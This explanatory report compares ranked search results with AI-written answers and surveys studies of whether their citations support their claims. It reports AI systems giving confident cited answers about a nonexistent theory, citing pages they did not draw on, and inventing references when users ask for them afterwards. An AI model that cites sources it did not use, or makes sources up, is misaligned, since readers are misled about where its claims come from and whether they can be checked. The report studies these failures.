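# Judging the quality of AI-written answers compared with ranked search results

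## How do search engines and chatbots turn a question into a result?

A web search engine finds pages that match a query and ranks them. For most of the history of web search, the result was a list of links, and users chose which pages to open and which to believe. Since 2023, search companies have also offered synthesised answers. Each is a single text written by a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A synthesised answer usually draws on several web pages and links to some of them. Google's version on its results page, called an AI Overview, usually appears above the ranked results. ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode (a conversational version of its search page) put the answer first and the links second. The term generative search covers all of these.

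A ranked list leaves the reader to compare sources, while a generative search system selects, compares and condenses them before the reader sees anything. Ranking is also hard to inspect, and people often judge ranked results badly, so it is unclear whether critics are right that generative search makes the quality of information harder to judge. In both cases, what the reader can check depends on how the system produced the result. Google's ranked results and AI-written answers start from the same index of the web.

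### Ranked search

Google's guide for website owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Nobody keeps a central register of web pages, so the engine first has to find them. Crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, find new pages by following links from pages they have already visited. Site owners can submit a list of their pages or forbid the crawler to fetch some of them. The crawler may also be unable to reach pages behind a login. An algorithm determines which sites Google's crawler visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each.

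During indexing, software analyses a page's text, title and images. It groups pages with much the same content and picks the most representative one to appear in results. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of web pages and other items, though not every page a crawler fetches is included.

The engine receives the query only at the third stage, when it looks up matching pages, scores them for relevance and quality, and sorts them. Google says hundreds of factors determine relevance but names only a few, such as the searcher's location, language and device. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google also says that sites can't pay to be crawled more often or ranked higher.

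Each entry in the resulting list has a title, the page's address and a snippet, which is a line or two of text, usually from the page itself. The reader can see from the address which website each result comes from, but still has to open some of the pages to get an answer.

### Earlier steps from lists to answers

Search engines began answering questions on the results page well before language models arrived. In 2012 Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. It supplies the facts, such as a birth date or a capital city, in the knowledge panel, a box beside the results. By 2014 featured snippets were common. Each one copies a passage word for word from one high-ranking page and shows it above the list of results, with a link to the page. Microsoft's new Bing offered conversational answers from a language model in early 2023,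 and Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024.

A reader who doubts a featured snippet can open the page it came from and look for the exact words. A synthesised answer is written in new sentences, and one sentence may combine facts from four pages, so the reader has to work out which page supports which fact before checking them.

### Generative search

Google describes its process in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, documentation for website owners that Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's guide to its generative features uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds.

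An ordinary search runs first. The system checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query and passes snippets from those pages to the language model. The model may then issue further searches that the reader never typed, which Google calls query fan-out. In the lawn example, these might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. The model writes its response using the retrieved pages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

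The system then cites pages that support the information in the response, which Google calls corroboration, and selects which links to display and how. It bases that selection partly on the relevance and quality signals from ranking, and partly on keeping the layout clear and the sources diverse. A link therefore marks a page that the system has matched to the text. In its description, Google does not promise that the wording came from that page, or that the reader sees every page the model drew on. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) illustrates the 2025 layout, in which a desktop browser showed up to three sources beside the overview, and a phone might show none until the reader tapped for more.

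A page can enter this process only if it is indexed and can appear in ordinary results with a snippet. Its site must also take part in Google's generative features, which site owners manage in Google's Search Console.

An older document, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), describes when an overview appears. A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph to produce overviews. Google aims to show them when they add something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the answer. It tries not to show them for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, may withhold them for breaking news, and limits them for searches with little good material on the web, which it calls data voids.

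Google argues that this design generally keeps overviews from "hallucinating" (confidently stating invented things) in the way other language models might, because they show only what good web results support. This is Google's own account of what the design should achieve. In the same document, Google warns that AI Mode, then an experiment, may present wrong information confidently, misread a page or miss its context, and treat two unlike things as equivalent, even though its training rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by its inputs. The answer may also follow the slant of the question, so that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" bring different replies. Google adds that AI Mode and AI Overviews will probably give different answers and links for the same query.

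### Answers with and without a search

A chatbot may answer without searching. Google explains in its documentation for developers who connect Gemini to Google Search that the model first analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the reply. If so, it generates one or more queries, processes the results and returns its text with a record of the queries, results and sources. Otherwise, the reply comes without that record, and Google does not count it as grounded.

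An AI-written answer can come from the model's internal knowledge alone, which it learned in training, or from retrieved pages, as Google intends for its AI Overviews. A model can name the capital of France without searching, for example. However, an answer from internal knowledge alone has no source pages for a reader to open, and the model's training ended at some date in the past.

The remaining possibility is a mixture, in which a model that has just retrieved six pages also fills gaps or adds background from what it learned in training. This is the hardest case to recognise, because nothing in the prose shows where one source ends and the other begins. A lack of links is weak evidence that the model did not search, since Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says only that some responses come without sources or related links. Even when an answer has links, some of its sentences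 may not be based on them.

### What makes information good

A single number is not enough to compare the two kinds of result, so the standard used here is information quality, meaning seven things taken together. Several of the examples below come from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which compared individual claims in overviews with the pages Google cited for them.

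- Accuracy is whether a statement is true. One overview described Artemis II, the crewed mission of April 2026, as orbiting the Moon, when the plan was to loop around it without entering orbit.
- Support is whether the cited pages confirm the statement. An overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, and none of its cited pages mentioned AXS.
- Credible sources are sources with a good record. A drug dosage from a national health service stands on firmer ground than the same dosage from an anonymous forum post.
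- Completeness is whether anything important is missing. Advice on a weedy lawn that covers only herbicides leaves out every method without chemicals.
- Balance is whether the answer gives competing views or considerations their due. A reply about iguanas that lists only their charms fails here.
- Timeliness is whether the information is current. For the finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, the closest match among one overview's sources concerned the 2025 ceremony.
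- Fitting confidence is whether the answer sounds as sure as its evidence allows. Two cited pages disagreed on whether the film *Good Grief* dates from 2023 or 2024, so an answer that flatly states 2024 is surer than its sources.

People confuse accuracy and support more than any other pair on this list. In May 2024, AI Overviews advised users to eat rocks. The advice was false but supported, because it came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and a checker who only compared the answer with that article would have passed it. The AXS claim may be true but unsupported, since AXS may well have sold tickets but none of the cited pages confirm it.

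A researcher can check whether cited pages support an answer using only the answer and those pages, and software can do much of the comparing. Checking whether the answer is accurate is slower and sometimes impossible, because someone has to establish the truth independently. Large studies therefore tend to measure support, and the rates of unsupported claims they report are not error rates.

### How often readers meet synthesised answers

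Google handles an estimated 14 billion queries a day, according to *Google Search*, a safety assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for children. The organisation's 2026 census found that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results. Google counted more than a billion users of AI Overviews in March 2025 and, according to Xu and colleagues, more than 2 billion by July. AI Mode is smaller but growing. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, and the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January, according to data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

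Estimates of how often searches bring up an AI overview depend on which queries the researchers used. Common Sense Media says AI answers appear at the top of "most queries in the U.S.", while Xu and colleagues found them on fewer than one query in seven in a sample of popular or rising searches from Google Trends. Because the queries matter so much, the two claims conflict less than they seem to. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) used a benchmark that combines several collections, including ORCAS (queries from Bing users), ELI5 (requests for simple explanations from a Reddit forum) and Amazon product searches. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) ran about 500 test queries in each of two languages.

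| Study | Queries sent to Google | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All trending queries | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries in question form | 64.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries in other forms | 9.5% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | Whole benchmark | 65.6% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | ORCAS | 51.5% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | ELI5 | 94.6% |
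| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | Amazon retail | 17.4% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | English test queries | 97.0% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | Chinese test queries | 97.6% |

Trending queries lower the rate at which overviews appear. Sport made up 51.4% of Xu and colleagues' sample, and without it the rate rises to about 18%. About 41% of the queries were two words long, and only 3.4% of those brought up an overview. Only 4,198 of the 55,393 queries (under 8%) were questions. If half had been questions, and the overview rates for questions and other queries had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 37%.

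Phrasing a query as a question seems to be only part of what triggers an AI overview. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* includes one set of queries written both as full questions and as bare keywords. The full questions brought up overviews 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%, a gap of about ten points. In the trending sample, the gap between questions and other queries was 55 points. The query sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that what people want to know matters more than how they phrase it. Someone who types the name of a football team probably wants a score, while someone who asks why a lawn has weeds wants an explanation. Within the trending sample, questions that began with "how" brought up an overview 84.3% of the time and those that began with "who" 47.9%. The rate also varied by topic, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 26.6% for health and 7.5%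 for politics. Google does not publish the thresholds behind these differences.

The ORCAS figure of 51.5% is probably the table's best guide to everyday use, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* treats it as the most representative of real users' queries. It would not apply to every search engine or language. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Baidu, the Chinese search engine, showed overviews for 82.0% of the Chinese test queries and 4.0% of the English ones.

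These rates also go out of date quickly. During the forty days that Xu and colleagues studied, the daily rate reached 32.1% on 2 April, when Artemis II launched. A bigger change came in September, for searches that include brand names. DemandSphere, a company that tracks search results daily, reports in *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) that the rate for these searches was near 27% for most of the month, rose to 90.5% on 27 September and then stayed above 80%. Brand-name searches are typically short and contain no question, so the 9.5% that Xu and colleagues measured for such queries in the spring may already be too low.

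## What does a synthesised answer hide that a ranked list shows?

When Google shows an AI Overview above its ranked results, a reader can compare the two directly. The table lists the steps from question to result and what the reader can see of each step.

| What the reader may want to know | Ranked results | Synthesised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which searches the system ran | The reader's own query, sometimes with added synonyms | Often several rewritten queries, usually out of sight |
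| Which pages it considered | Visible in order, as far as the reader scrolls | Usually only the pages it cites |
| Which pages it rejected | Low-ranked pages stay on the list; pages outside the index never appear | No trace |
| Which page a statement came from | Each snippet sits under its own page's title and address | Links near some sentences, none near others |
| Where the sources disagree | Visible when the snippets differ | Visible only if the text mentions it |
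| How old each page is | Many entries carry a date | Often clear only after opening the link |
| Whether the search found anything useful | Few results, or plainly irrelevant ones | The system may write an answer anyway |
| Why these pages came out on top | Hidden | Hidden |

Several of these rows draw on *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, September 2025), which compares Google's ranked results with five generative systems on 4,706 queries. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, political topics, product reviews and one day's trending searches. The systems were AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search, Perplexity's Sonar, and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searches and one that decides for each query. Most of the comparison covers the 81% of queries for which Google produced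 an overview in the United States.

Gemini turned the question "What are the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission?" into two keyword searches, one ending in "goals" and the other in "objectives". That change did no harm, but if a rewrite had narrowed the question, the finished answer might not have shown it. Ranked engines also add synonyms to queries before searching, as Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking Search*, a research proposal from Google. But the reader of a list can at least notice when the titles returned are about something else.

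A nearly empty list also shows the reader that the search found little. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, asked two generative search products about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both gave confident explanations with citations. A conventional engine would typically have reported no match. The products date from early 2024 and may behave better now, but the reader still depends on the system to report that it found nothing.

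In another of their examples, from November 2023, Google's experimental generative search answered the mistyped query "problems with abort" with a warning that abortion made an infection four times as likely. The answer reversed the comparison in the *Texas Tribune* article it cited, which said that, among women whose waters had broken early, infection was four times as likely in those who continued the pregnancy as in those who ended it. A snippet can also mislead by leaving out context, but it normally keeps the page's own wording.

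Disagreement between sources is harder to compare across the two formats. Kirsten and colleagues collected 209 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is now rare for K-pop songs to have full Korean titles. All ten top results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions. The generative systems answered yes 55% of the time, no 19% of the time and gave a mixed reply in the remaining 26%, so about three-quarters of their answers took one side. Some answers changed sides when the researchers repeated the query. The contrast is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that another language model found hard to call. Their "mixed" label also covers text that takes no position, so a list with nine yes results and one irrelevant snippet would count as divided.

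### What ranked search also hides

A reader can see which page came first but can't find out why. Google doesn't disclose most of its ranking factors, and there may be no short formula to disclose. In modern ranking, as Metzler and colleagues describe it, an engine gathers candidate pages and one or more models, often neural networks, reorder them. Engineers train these models partly on large records of earlier users' behaviour. The top result on lawn weeds might rank first because of its expertise, its popularity or the searcher's location, and the list looks the same in each case.

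A ranked list also does not show what it leaves out. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) notes that this includes pages the engine indexed but did not return, and pages it never indexed. Being indexed does not show that a page is good either, because search engines apply a very low quality threshold when they admit documents, according to *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* (2023). Shah and Bender also cite the information scholar Safiya Noble, who found that searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography, which would have misled a user who took the ranking as a neutral picture of the world.

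Neither a synthesised answer nor a ranked list reliably shows whether a person wrote a source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of the unique sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as AI-generated. They did not test ranked results, so the study does not show whether ranked lists contain a smaller share.

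Synthesised answers are no more open than ranked lists, because the same undisclosed scoring decides which pages reach the language model. The model then makes a further selection that the reader cannot see. Readers cannot work out that selection from the list under an overview, since on average 53% of the web domains behind an overview were missing from the top ten results.

### Answers from internal knowledge

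A system that answers without searching hides the most, because it has no pages to show. Kirsten and colleagues found the median number of links that each system returned for each set of queries. Averaged over the sets, the median was 10 for ranked results, 9 for AI Overviews, 4 for the version of GPT-4o that always searches and 0 for the version that chooses whether to search. The version that chooses hardly ever searched outside the product queries and a set about recent executive orders. Its answers were still fluent and averaged 939 characters.

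Generative systems can often reasonably answer without searching. When each system was asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, GPT-4o with optional search got every one right without looking anything up. The only mistake came from an AI Overview, which confused the country of Georgia with the American state and answered "Atlanta". Overviews cited almost six pages per capital on average, so having sources did not prevent the error.

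A synthesised answer can be wrong when the facts have changed since the model was trained. On 15 September 2025, just after the British former boxing champion Ricky Hatton died, "ricky hatton cause of death" was among the top 100 searches on Google Trends. GPT-4o with optional search had no access to the news, gave an uncertain answer and incorrectly reported that he was alive.

A dated list of headlines would have corrected this before the reader opened a page. It would have shown reports of Hatton's death from several news organisations, all published that day or the day before. If no headline gave a cause, the reader would have had some reason to think it wasn't public. The AI-written answer didn't show how old its information was, so a reader who noticed its uncertainty could not have told whether reporters were unsure or the model was out of date.

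The case is evidence against answering without a search. It is weaker evidence against synthesis, because the version of GPT-4o that always searches did well on the same day's trending queries. The researchers used a language model to list the distinct points found across all the systems' results for a query, then measured the share each system covered. GPT-4o covered 72% when it always searched and 51% when search was optional, while ranked results covered 67%.

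Answers written without a search may also have become rarer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analysed 602 prompts and found that, among those with usable records, ChatGPT ran a search for 98.6%, Google for 99.7% and Perplexity for all of them. They designed the prompts themselves, and some explicitly asked for sources, so the rates could be different in ordinary use.

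Even when an AI system searches before answering, some sentences may come from what the model learned in training, and the system has no sources to show for them. According to *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), language models do not record which documents their text draws on and generally cannot work it out later. If a user asks for references afterwards, the model often invents them.

### Pages that a system reads but does not cite

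Even when a system searches, its citations may cover only part of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and compare the replies. For each answer, the researchers counted the different pages in the system's search log and subtracted the number cited.

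| Model family | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited | Answers with no logged page visit | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 34% | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 2% | 11% |

GPT-4o appears to cite everything it reads, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs. About 7% of the model's citations pointed to pages missing from its log, which suggests that the log was incomplete or that the model cited some pages from memory, but outsiders cannot tell which. Gemini's 92% should also be read with care, because the answers came through developer interfaces, and Google's consumer apps may have shown sources that these answers lacked.

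The researchers call the gap exploitation, since publishers get no credit for pages that a system has used. But an uncited page may have been useless, and careful human writers also read more than they cite. The study assumed that every logged page was relevant and did not test whether the uncited ones affected the text. A page can also go uncited because it contradicted the answer, and readers can't tell when that has happened. With a ranked list, they could still have opened the contradicting page, provided it ranked high enough.

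A cited page may also have contributed very little to the answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far each cited page shaped the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shared vocabulary and phrases make up 45% of the score, and the rest depends on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer cites the page. ChatGPT cited about 7 sources per prompt, with an average score of 0.27. Google cited about 12 and Perplexity about 16, both with an average of 0.06. Some of this difference is expected, because each page has less room when an answer cites more of them. The score also measures resemblance, so two pages with the same facts can both score well even if the answer drew on only one. Still, the number of links beside an overview is poor evidence of how many pages shaped it.

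### Citations that fit a sentence without having produced it

A reader who opens a citation may find the claim there even though the system didn't get it from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation.) A correct citation is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

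Their example is the question of Germany's capital. A model receives one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If it takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it generates the answer from its training and then finds a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text in both cases. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is wrong.

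They tested for this by planting text. Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from documents, first answered real search questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then added a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four words or word fragments, to a different passage and ran the question again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage had been chosen at random. If the passage was relevant but had not been cited the first time, the share was 57%, so a few matching words were often enough to attract a citation.

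The 57% comes from a single model, and later work suggests that it should not be taken as a general rate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added a control in which they left out the planted words. They subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

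In one of Khan and Bhuyan's runs, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a fourth set with passages from the wider web. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Their raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the model cited them every time even without planted words, so the high rate was not evidence that planting had an effect. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to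 search and reason by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

These tests show that matching words can move a citation. They can't show where the answer came from, and the planted words sometimes make the doctored passage support the answer a little. For more direct evidence, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation.

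Whether the model cited a document depended in large part on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer as it wrote the answer was not among the strongest influences. In one test, strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on accuracy. Citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes in this model. The experiments used short factual questions, and large commercial systems may work differently.

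Some commercial systems may not be built to be faithful. Wallat and colleagues note that any method that writes the answer first and finds support afterwards is unfaithful by design. Google seems to describe something close to this when it says that AI Overviews looks for pages that corroborate the response.

An unfaithful citation, one the model did not use to produce its answer, can be good enough for checking a single fact. If a national health service page confirms a dosage, the reader can rely on that page whether or not the model used it. But unfaithful citations can mislead a reader who treats them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Five supporting links may look like five reasons for a conclusion that the model had already drawn from its training data. A link to a recent page may make an answer based on older data look current. This problem rarely arises with ranked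 results, because the snippet and the link normally come from the same page.

### Should a search engine give answers at all?

In 2021, before any of these products existed, Metzler and colleagues argued that search should return answers of the quality a human expert would give. They saw the ranked list as a symptom of a problem, because it gives users a selection of possible answers and imposes a "significant cognitive burden". They considered language models alone inadequate, because these were "dilettantes" that made things up and could not point to supporting documents. They proposed replacing the index with a single model that had learned both the content of documents and which document each piece came from.

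"Rethinking Search" compares three ways of answering a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A specialist search engine returned a list of relevant documents, and an ordinary language model wrote a fluent reply with no sources. The paper's proposed system would set out the evidence on both sides with references. Its answers should draw on authoritative sources, show where information came from, avoid bias, represent different perspectives fairly and use language the reader could understand. The paper also warns that a system that generates text and citations separately might produce mismatches between them. Unlike the proposed system, today's products keep the index and add a language model to it.

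Shah and Bender replied that people search for more than answers. They also learn what kinds of sources exist, compare them and often work out what they should have asked. For example, a tenant might type "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A synthesised answer could combine any of these and link to one or two, so the tenant would not learn how varied the sources are or that some are dangerous.

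Shah and Bender give another example of someone looking for a 24-hour advice nurse. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurer. A list naming several organisations might help the user realise this, but a single phone number would not. They accept that a direct answer can work well when the user knows exactly what to look up.

Part of their case rested on the limits of language models, and that part is now much less convincing. Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, still argued that a correct answer from a language model is correct "just by chance", but chance cannot explain 249 correct capitals out of 249. Her stronger argument would apply even to a system that was always right. She imagines a medical search that returns a university hospital, the health website WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum.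 Over many such searches, a user learns which of these to trust and for what, and a finished answer takes away that practice. The forum may also lead the user to people with the same illness.

Memon and West argue that readers need links to tell the BBC from a random blog. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, takes the opposing view: "If you can directly answer somebody's question, nobody needs those 10 blue links." His remark is a weak defence of synthesis, since most generative systems now show links.

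A better defence of synthesised answers is that a list only offers the chance to compare sources. Kirsten and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users rarely look beyond the first ten results and often not beyond the first three. A newcomer may also learn little from seeing Dr. Oz next to a university hospital without knowing either one's record. For a reader who would never have opened four pages, a good answer could explain who makes each claim and how strong the evidence is. It could also translate a source from a language the reader doesn't know. Shah and Bender thought that a dialogue system would need "science-fiction level advances" to match a human specialist such as the advice nurse, who would ask about the caller's insurance, but chatbots can now ask that question.

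Defenders of synthesis can add that much of the hiding is a design choice. Strauss and colleagues note that tools to record every search, retrieved page and citation already exist, and they call on companies to publish these records in a standard form. Shah and Bender object that naming a range of views isn't enough unless the reader also learns how widely supported each one is. Ranked lists don't provide that either, because ten results aren't a representative sample of expert opinion. Shah and Bender also complain that people who spread misinformation can get their material into the results beside credible sources.

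This defence describes what synthesised answers could be. Kirsten and colleagues measured how much existing ones cover. Over all their queries, ranked results covered 78% of the distinct points, and the generative systems covered between 71% and 78%. For most questions, then, a synthesised answer left out little that a page of snippets would have mentioned. The gap was wider among the tenth of queries on which the systems agreed least, where ranked results covered 67% at the median, AI Overviews 55% and GPT-4o with optional search 48%. Those queries were mostly vague, malformed or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?" The list therefore still had a clear advantage for people who don't yet know what to ask, the group Shah and Bender were most concerned about.

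## Do the cited pages support what the answer says?

An answer can cover every important point and still misreport the pages it cites. To measure how often this happens, researchers split answers into sentences or claims and check each one against the cited sources. Their results range from about half of sentences supported in four early products in 2023 to 89% of claims supported in Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026. The products changed a great deal in those three years, but some of the gap exists because the researchers counted different things.

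### Splitting an answer into claims

An answer may state twelve facts, eleven of them from its sources and one that appears in none of them, so a single rating of the whole answer isn't very informative. Researchers therefore split the answer into claims, fetch the text of the cited pages, and label each claim by comparing it with that text. People did all the labelling in 2023, but language models now do most of it because a study may include 100,000 claims. People then relabel some of the claims by hand to test how reliable the labels are.

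Xu and colleagues illustrate the first step with an AI Overview about the 2026 draft of the NFL, the American football league. It contained two sentences, a timetable and a list of broadcasters, which their software turned into thirteen claims, such as the starting time of each session and the name of each channel. Every claim had to make sense alone, so "the three-day event" became "the 2026 NFL Draft". Opinions, advice and headings did not count as claims.

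The example also shows how splitting an answer into claims can omit a fact. The overview named ESPN among the broadcasters, but the list of claims includes ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes and leaves out ESPN itself. If that fact had been false, the later steps would not have detected the error.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support:

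citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements about the world

Each sentence counted as one statement and was expected to have a citation, even if it was as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The only exceptions were sentences about the system itself and questions to the user.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the sentence they are attached to:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

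N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose an answer about cycling has three sentences:

- The first names two benefits, a healthier heart and lower cholesterol, and cites two pages. One page confirms the heart benefit and the other confirms the cholesterol benefit.
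- The second mentions better sleep and cites a page that is only about running.
- The third has no citation.

The citations fully support one of the three sentences, so citation recall is 33%. Two of the three citations are useful, so citation precision is 67%. If the first page had confirmed both benefits, the second would have added nothing, and precision would have fallen to 33%.

A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it attached every page on the web to every sentence, its recall would be high and its precision close to zero. If it wrote ten sentences and gave one of them a single good citation, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. For the reader, low recall means statements with nothing to check them against, and low precision means links that lead nowhere useful. Liu and colleagues also combine the two in their harmonic mean, called F1, which is low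 if either measure is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the cycling answer, F1 is 0.44.

### Four early systems

Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four generative search systems in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators read the answers and the cited pages, taking about four minutes for each answer with citations. They also rated how useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

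| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat's low score lowers the average recall to 51.5%. The other three systems average 65%, but later papers often quote the 51.5% as if it described generative search in general. Recall also depended on the question. It was 63.4% for old Google searches that had a short factual answer and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which no web page answers directly.

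The systems that people found most useful had the least precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. This is suggestive at best because it rests on only four systems, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied sentences closely from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution. A system that copies less closely can write a more relevant answer, but it also has more chances to misreport its sources.

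These figures date from early 2023, when neither ChatGPT nor Google's chatbot Bard offered citations within the text. They measure only whether the cited pages support the sentences. Liu and colleagues did not judge whether the sentences were true, because they considered that too difficult for all but the simplest claims.

### AI Overviews in spring 2026

Xu and colleagues used claim-by-claim checking on the overviews they had collected from Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, extracted the claims and compared each one with the full text of every page the overview cited. They could check 7,491 overviews, containing 98,020 claims.

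| Label | What the cited pages say about the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | At least one page confirms it directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it in broader or less exact terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | They disagree with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | They do not mention it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The labels are based on the cited pages, so "Incorrect" means that a cited page contradicts the claim, and the page itself could be wrong. Xu and colleagues count Clear and Vague claims as supported (89.0%) and the other 11.0% as unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims are facts that appear on none of the pages.

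The line between supported and unsupported claims is debatable on both sides. A claim about when the 2026 Oscars finished was labeled Vague, which counts as supported, even though the closest match was for 2025. If every Vague claim had counted as unsupported, the unsupported share would have been 15.4%. Ambiguous claims do count as unsupported, even though one page can support such a claim while another contradicts it.

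Xu and colleagues checked both stages by hand. For the extraction, two graduate students read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims that the software had drawn from them. They rejected 24 claims and found 273 facts that the software had missed, which means it had captured 83% of the facts. If the missing facts were supported less often than the others, the true unsupported share would be higher than 11%.

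To test the software's labels, two annotators judged 100 claims again, 20 for each label, and settled their disagreements. The software's label matched theirs for 98. In the other two cases it overrated the support, and it never marked a supported claim as Incorrect or Omitted. This is reassuring about the failures the software reported, but it is weaker evidence about the claims it passed, because the annotators checked only 20 of the 82,933 Clear claims. If one Clear claim in twenty lacked support, the unsupported share would rise by about four percentage points.

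Missing data probably makes the overviews look worse than they were. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which supply about 14% of the pages that overviews cite. A claim taken from a YouTube video could therefore look unsupported. Of the 9,449 claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

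That assumption is very generous. About 1,400 of the 5,658 claims were labelled Incorrect, meaning that a page the software had read contradicted them. Even if a video agreed with one of these claims, the sources would then conflict, which the study also counts as a failure. With those claims left in, the rate would be about 6.7%.

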